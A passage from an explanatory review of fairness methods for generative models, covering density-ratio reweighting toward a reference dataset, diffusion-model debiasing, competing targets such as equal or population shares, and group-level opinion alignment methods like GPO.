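$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0 - (1-\alpha_1)}$$

In the example, this gives (0.48 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.5. For StyleGAN2, the correction moved the estimate from 61.0% to 63.8%, much closer to the human count.

The 2.35% and the 2020 paper's 49.3% are on different scales, so they can differ this much without contradicting each other. The 2023 paper's percentages are relative changes in the measured group share, according to its supplement, whereas Grover and colleagues report changes in the discrepancy. If a model goes from 52.5% women to 51.25%, its discrepancy halves, but the share of women falls by only 2.4%.

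Even so, it isn't clear where the 2.35% comes from. The example in the supplement is a different comparison, in which the weighted model has a discrepancy of 0.107 for the 90/10 split with the smallest reference dataset, equivalent to 57.6% women. If weighting had halved the discrepancy in that test, the share of women would have fallen from about 65%, a relative change of roughly 11%.

The criticism also seems weaker for comparisons between models than for the shares themselves. By the formula above, if the same attribute classifier is equally accurate on two models' images, the measured difference between their shares is the true difference multiplied by $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, or 0.94 in the example. A real improvement therefore looks slightly smaller, and the classifier can't make one appear where there is none. Its errors can still distort percentage changes in the discrepancy when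 a model is close to its target, because a small error in the measured share is then large relative to the remaining discrepancy.

For gender on CelebA, even the offset was small. Teo and colleagues trained an attribute classifier for that dataset with accuracies of 97.6% and 97.9%, and it classified 50.1% of a test set as women when exactly half were. The 4.98% error came from a classifier with less even accuracies, for a different version of the dataset. Hair colour is a bigger concern, because their black-hair classifier was about 88% accurate and measured a true share of 90% as 80.3%. The 2020 paper's classifier for gender and hair colour together had about the same overall accuracy, so the paper's result for that combination deserves the least confidence.

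Grover and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2020, that attribute classifiers "can have blind spots especially when evaluated on generated data", and suggested human evaluation as future work. The human labels in the 2023 study provide some of that evaluation, and the results are fairly reassuring. The gender classifier's accuracies were 94.0% and 98.4% on StyleGAN2 images, compared with 94.7% and 98.3% on real photographs.

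Teo and colleagues also retrained the 2020 models from the original code. After correction, the share of the larger gender group fell from 73.8% with equal weights to 69.0% with importance weights. The confidence intervals didn't overlap, and Teo and colleagues conclude that the method is effective. The relative change is 6.5%, more than the 4.98% error that had cast doubt on the method. But 69% is still far from half, and the discrepancy fell by only about a fifth. They don't report the skew or the size of the reference dataset for this test, so the result can't be compared directly with the original 49.3%. For hair colour, the larger group's share fell only from 80.3% to 78.5%.

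### What happened with diffusion models

Kim, Na and colleagues (2024) gave the method a harder test in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*. The team, which overlaps with the one behind discriminator guidance, trained diffusion models with the same four options as the 2020 paper, but with a new method in place of conditioning. The table gives FID against the full unbiased dataset, with the size of the reference dataset as a percentage. FFHQ is another dataset of faces, and its skewed part here is 90% women.

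| Dataset and reference size | Reference only | Equal weights | 2020 weights | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16.47 | 12.99 | 15.79 | 11.51 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 5.19 | 7.35 | 4.28 | 4.06 |
| FFHQ, 1.25% | 12.69 | 8.59 | 11.68 | 8.06 |
| FFHQ, 12.5% | 6.22 | 5.75 | 5.60 | 4.83 |
| CelebA, 5% | 2.82 | 3.55 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

With the smallest reference datasets for CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, the 2020 weights gave a worse FID than equal weights, although the method was designed for small reference datasets. The cause was an overconfident density-ratio classifier. In an FFHQ test with 80% women and a 12.5% reference, the classifier gave more than 75% of the skewed photographs a weight below 0.01. If the datasets differed only in their proportions of women and men, the correct weights would be 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men. Training therefore made little use of most of the skewed data,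 and the results were close to those from the reference dataset alone.

Kim and colleagues fix this by adding noise. Noisy versions of the two datasets overlap more, so the classifier has more trouble telling them apart and its odds become more accurate. A diffusion model already trains on images at every noise level $t$, so they train the classifier at every level too and use its ratio $w^t$ twice, as a weight on the loss and as a correction to the score the model learns:

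$$\nabla \log p_{\text{ref}}^{t}(x) = \nabla \log p_{\text{bias}}^{t}(x) + \nabla \log w^{t}(x)$$

The score correction is the same kind used in discriminator guidance, except that it is applied during training and removes dataset bias. It also accounted for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% reference dataset, the noise-dependent weights alone gave an FID of 13.27, slightly worse than equal weights. The score correction alone gave 11.62, and the two together gave 11.51.

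On CelebA, the 2020 weights and the new method have nearly equal FID scores, 2.43 and 2.40, but the new method comes closer to the target proportions. Women without black hair made up 34.6% of the images with the 2020 weights and 31.0% with the new method, against a target of 25%. Calculated from the reported shares of all four groups, the fairness discrepancies are about 0.15 and 0.09.

### Other ways to reach the target

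Transfer learning avoids density ratios by training a model on a large dataset and then adapting it to the small reference dataset. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung proposed this in an earlier paper. Teo and colleagues report a discrepancy of 0.105 for it on the 90/10 split with a 10% reference, compared with 0.107 for importance weighting. By their later argument, that difference is too small to mean much.

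Density-ratio weighting still serves as a baseline in recent work. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) compares its method with a diffusion model trained on weighted examples. These weights are meant to break a misleading link between an image's label and the information the model receives, rather than to match the output to a reference dataset.

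Many newer methods for fair image generation steer the trained model as it generates, without retraining it. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) replaces the reference dataset with written descriptions, such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses". An image-text matching network estimates which description is closest to each unfinished image. The method then assigns the images in each batch to groups in the target proportions and steers each image toward its group.

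On a diffusion model of celebrity faces, this reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.257 to 0.008, after CLEAM correction, and improved FID from 54.9 to 50.7. The reduction was less complete on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, where the discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.200. d'Audiffret and colleagues compare their method with other ways of debiasing diffusion models, but not with the 2020 algorithm.

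The 2020 algorithm needs a representative dataset but no list of groups, so in principle it can correct a skew that nobody has noticed. Steering by description needs no such dataset, but someone has to name each attribute, and correcting one can change another. In one test, adjusting the share of people with eyeglasses also changed the ratio of men to women. Steering also can't supply what the model rarely generates. Male nurses, for example, remained hard to produce with Stable Diffusion.

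## Who chooses the reference distribution

In the first draft of the 2020 paper, from October 2019, Grover and colleagues called the small dataset "unbiased" and listed unbiased generation as a goal. By June 2020 they were calling it a "reference" dataset and had scaled back the goal to output close in distribution to that reference. They conceded in a footnote to the June version that "there may not be concept of a dataset devoid of bias", though careful collection can make some sources more representative than others.

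They don't explain the change, and the method is the same in both versions. The newer wording is easier to defend. Anyone with the reference dataset can check whether a model's output resembles it, but checking that output is "unbiased" requires first deciding what it should look like.

Grover and colleagues give the World Bank and biotech firms as examples of good references, crediting them with collecting representative data by methods that don't scale. But one of their two sources on biotech firms is an article titled "23andme has a problem when it comes to ancestry reports for people of color", so data they describe as representative had gaps.

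In the experiments, Grover and colleagues set the target themselves by putting equal numbers of men and women from CelebA into the reference dataset. In the test with gender and hair colour, each of the four groups made up a quarter of the target. Presumably nobody thinks portraits in general should be split this evenly, but an even split is a convenient way to test whether the method can match a target.

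### Three references for one dataset

The algorithm would have worked the same way with any other reference distribution. The table shows the results for the earlier dataset of 90 women and 10 men with three different references, assuming that the weights are exact and the model learns the weighted data perfectly.

| Reference (women/men) | Weight per woman | Weight per man | Effective sample size | Discrepancy from own reference | Discrepancy from an even split |
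|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.556 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 30/70 | 0.333 | 7 | 20 | 0 | 0.283 |
| 90/10 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.566 |

The fairness discrepancy is zero in all three cases because it measures distance from whichever reference someone supplied. With the 90/10 reference, the ideal classifier can't distinguish the datasets, so every weight is 1 and the model learns the original skew, which is a complete success by the paper's measure.

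Since the reference needs no labels, the person supplying it may not know its proportions. Someone who accidentally picks a dataset with a 30/70 split will get a model with the same split, and won't be able to detect the mistake from the discrepancy, which will be zero.

### Equal shares or population shares

Equal shares are the simplest target. They require no population statistics, keep a small group from nearly disappearing, and correct some very lopsided models. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) generated 100 images of a "doctor" with the text-to-image model SDXL and found only 6 women. For "engineer" they found none. A target that matched the real workforce would also require more women here, so the two targets differ only in how many.

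Of Grover's later papers, PopAlign comes closest to the 2020 paper's problem. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the one people prefer. Li and colleagues compare sets of pictures rather than single ones, because a single picture of a male doctor isn't a mistake. Images from prompts such as "female engineer" and "Asian male engineer" form the preferred set, and images from the plain prompt form the rejected one. Training on these sets reduced SDXL's gender discrepancy by 0.233 and its race discrepancy by 0.408, with similar image quality.

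The difficulty with equal shares is deciding which groups to count. Li and colleagues took their six racial categories from the classifier that they used to label faces, and these include both "Asian" and "Indian". Equal shares would give the two categories a third of all images between them. If the classifier's designers had merged them, the same people would get a fifth. (Li and colleagues note that their list isn't exhaustive.)

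Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, made a similar problem precise for tools that reconstruct a sharp photograph from a blurry one. Their starting point was a tool called PULSE, which had turned a low-resolution picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Write $x^*$ for the true photograph, $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, and $c_i$ for a group. One of their definitions, proportional representation, requires each group's share of the output to match its share of the input:

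$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i) = \Pr(x^* \in c_i)$$

Another, representation demographic parity, requires the tool to be equally reliable for every group:

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid x^* \in c_i) = \Pr(\hat{x} \in c_j \mid x^* \in c_j)$$

Despite its name, this second condition requires equal success rates, not equal shares of the output. Jalal and colleagues prove that it conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group is a majority and the blur sometimes hides who belongs to that group.

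Suppose 80% of users are women, and the photographs are so blurry that they give no clue about gender. A tool that draws a woman 80% of the time keeps the proportions right, but it represents 80% of women correctly and only 20% of men. A tool that flips a coin gets half of each group right, but half of its output is men. With two groups of unequal size, a tool can keep the proportions right and be equally accurate for both groups only if it always gets gender right. If the majority's share of users is $p$ and the common success rate is $r$, the majority's share of the output is $rp + (1-r)(1-p)$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives $r(2p-1) = 2p-1$, so $r$ must be 1 unless $p = 1/2$.

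The coin flip treats men and women as equally common. Jalal and colleagues propose a general version that equalizes success rates by reweighting the groups, training a GAN on the reweighted distribution, and sampling from the reconstructions that are plausible under that GAN. The reweighting requires a list of groups, and the result holds only for that list. The researchers also prove that if South Asian and East Asian people can't always be told apart in a blurry photograph, no tool can be equally reliable across the groups white and Asian and also across the groups white, South Asian and East Asian.

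Using population shares as the reference avoids this problem. If a model's output matches the full distribution of a population, every group has the right share, however anyone later defines the categories. The 2020 algorithm has the same advantage when its reference is a representative sample.

But someone still has to choose the population. For a tool that sharpens photographs, the obvious choice is the people in the photographs. A model that generates new faces has no such group to match, and the demographic proportions of the world, a country and a website's users all differ. Matching a real population also preserves the results of past exclusion. If a profession kept women out for decades, its current membership is a questionable guide to how a model should depict it.

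### Shares that depend on the request

Both standards described so far set one target for everything a model generates. But a text-to-image model receives a different request each time, and for some requests an even split is factually wrong. Stanford Law School's *AI Fairness Through Difference Awareness* gives the well-known example of Google's Gemini, which depicted a Native American man, a Black man and an Asian man when asked for pictures of the Founding Fathers of the United States.

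Jalal and colleagues have a definition that fits this case, conditional proportional representation. It applies the population rule separately to each input $y$:

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid y) = \Pr(x^* \in c_i \mid y)$$

In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), the condition $y$ is a blurry photograph, but the paper points out that it could also be a prompt for a text-to-image model. If the prompt is "the Founding Fathers", the correct share of women is zero.

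Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how instructions to show diverse people affect the accuracy of historical images. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of the participants in real historical events, with and without one of two such instructions. A classifier labelled the faces, and they compared the labels with demographic information from Wikipedia. Either instruction lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present from 64.9% to about 56.5%.

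The plain prompts weren't very accurate either. Without a diversity instruction, DALL-E 3's images contained an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the historical record, out of seven possible. The diversity instructions raised the excess to 2.0 or 2.2. Some of the excess may come from the face classifier, since one mislabelled face in a crowd can add a group. When Wan and colleagues had a language model retrieve information about the event and add it to the diversity prompt, accuracy rose to about 69%, higher than with no diversity instruction.

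Historical events are the easy case because they have a right answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) separate descriptive tests, which concern the world as it is, from normative ones, which depend on stated values. They also identify correlation tests, which leave open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One example compares how a language model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". "A photo of a doctor" seems to be the same kind of request, and this is where equal shares and population shares conflict.

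Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. One question is which headwear a shop with a no-hats rule could make a job applicant remove. The shop can ban a baseball cap, but US law generally requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. The language models Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones.

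Instructions to avoid bias usually made the models worse at recognising real differences. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither gender was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences led the models to draw distinctions where none belonged. A single general instruction is therefore unlikely to be enough, at least for 2024 models like these.

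Someone still has to choose the target when it is tailored to the request. Applying the conditional rule to "a doctor" means deciding whether the target is doctors worldwide, doctors in the user's country, or the doctors that users have in mind. For requests that leave this open, Wang and colleagues suggest giving the user several options, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a gender-neutral Turkish sentence. The 2020 algorithm can't do any of this by itself. Its face generator receives no request, and a separate reference dataset for every possible prompt would be impractical.

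### Group Preference Optimization

Grover later worked on a problem in which each group has its own target, and the targets are opinions instead of faces. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes a way to predict a group's answers to survey questions from a few of its other answers. The method, GPO, adds a small neural network to an existing language model.

Each training example consists of a survey question, one of its possible answers, and the share of a group that chose it. The language model converts the question and answer into a list of numbers, $x_i$, and the share is $y_i$. Training then repeats three steps:

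1. Pick a group $g$ at random from the training groups.
2. Show the network a random selection of $m$ of the group's $n$ examples, including the shares.
3. Have it predict the shares for the remaining examples, and adjust it to make the true shares more probable.

In symbols, write $C$ for the $m$ examples that the network sees with their shares. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the average, over groups and values of $m$, of

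$$\sum_{\text{hidden } i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, C)$$

Training on many groups teaches the network to infer a group's views from examples. It can then do the same for a new group without further training.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on two collections of surveys. They used 500 questions from OpinionQA, which covers 22 American groups defined by traits such as party, religion and income. They also used 2,554 questions and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. The language models were Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B Chat, both small by current standards. They gave the network 15 or 20 examples from each new group.

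For OpinionQA, the alignment score measures how far the predicted answers must move along the answer scale to match the real ones. Suppose a group's answers to a question with four ordered options split 40/30/20/10, and the prediction is 30/30/20/20. Matching them requires moving 10% of the answers three places, a distance of 0.3 out of a possible 3, so the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. The score is generous, since predicting 25% for every option would still get 0.83.

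With Alpaca, GPO scored between 0.920 and 0.946 on OpinionQA, depending on how many groups it had trained on. Averaged over both language models, it beat the next best method by 7.1% on the American groups and 8.4% on the countries. The next best method for the American groups was fine-tuning the language model itself to learn from examples, which took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO in the country tests. Putting the examples in the prompt did worse than giving the model no information about the group.

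The American result probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The same person can be a Democrat, a woman and a college graduate, so a "new" group may include many people whose answers already counted towards the training groups. Countries don't overlap in this way, so the second result is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that surveys may not represent a whole group, that all the data was in English, and that multiple-choice answers are much simpler than the text people usually want from a language model.

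### How the two methods compare

Both the 2020 paper and GPO use a few examples to represent a target that nobody has written down. Neither method needs the target group's name. Giving GPO the group's identity lowered its best OpinionQA score from 0.946 to 0.926, perhaps because the small network lacks the general knowledge to use it.

The idea that GPO continues the earlier work is an interpretation. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2019 paper once, as an example of weighting a model's responses, and don't cite the 2020 paper. On his homepage, Grover says only that his group develops AI systems that "interact and reason with limited supervision", which describes both projects without connecting them.

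The 2020 algorithm needs one reference for everybody, so its users must settle every disagreement about the target before training. GPO can serve conservatives and liberals separately, but someone must later decide which group's views a particular answer should follow. It has no rule for combining groups. It will also reproduce a group's harmful views as faithfully as any others, a risk that Zhao and colleagues raise in their ethics statement.

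### Matching a spread of views

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. The 2020 paper had a similar goal for pictures of people, as does GPO for predicting opinions within each group. Sorensen and colleagues' definition also takes the population as given, so someone still has to choose it, just as someone has to choose a reference dataset.

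Language models don't necessarily meet this standard by default. Zhao and colleagues found that an unadjusted Llama 2 13B Chat matched the groups' answers less well than an even split across the options would have. They suggest that safety training may have pushed the model towards the least harmful answer.

The way people use accurate predictions can also remove the variation in them. If 60% of a group prefers one answer and 40% another, choosing answers at random in those proportions preserves the split. But Zhao and colleagues propose using GPO to pick the best of several responses, which would favour the majority's answer every time. Jalal and colleagues found the same effect in images. With a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of blurry cat images into dogs but only 2% of blurry dog images into cats.

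Preference training can have this effect too. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that the gap between a model's opinions and a group's actual distribution of opinions widened significantly during DPO training. It proposes training the model to generate beliefs in the same proportions as the group holds them, then write a response expressing each generated belief. DPO also has its own reference, the starting model, and training keeps the new model close to it. According to course slides from Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the choice of this starting model determines whose preferences count more.

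Mondal, Stokes and colleagues (2025), in *Group Preference Alignment*, identify group differences in real conversations with language models rather than in surveys. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* changes the training by comparing each response's reward with past rewards for the same preference group.

GPO did less well when tested on individuals in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). It predicted which of two chatbot responses a particular user had preferred with 54% to 58% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On one of the two datasets, PRISM, it was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more accurate than a language model given no information about the user. On the other, Chatbot Arena, the differences were within the margin of error.

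Ryan and colleagues had kept only comparisons on which AI judges disagreed, so high scores were unlikely. Predicting individuals' answers is also a different task from matching a population's distribution of answers. Someone who knew only that a population split 60/40 on a question could predict its members' answers correctly at most 60% of the time.
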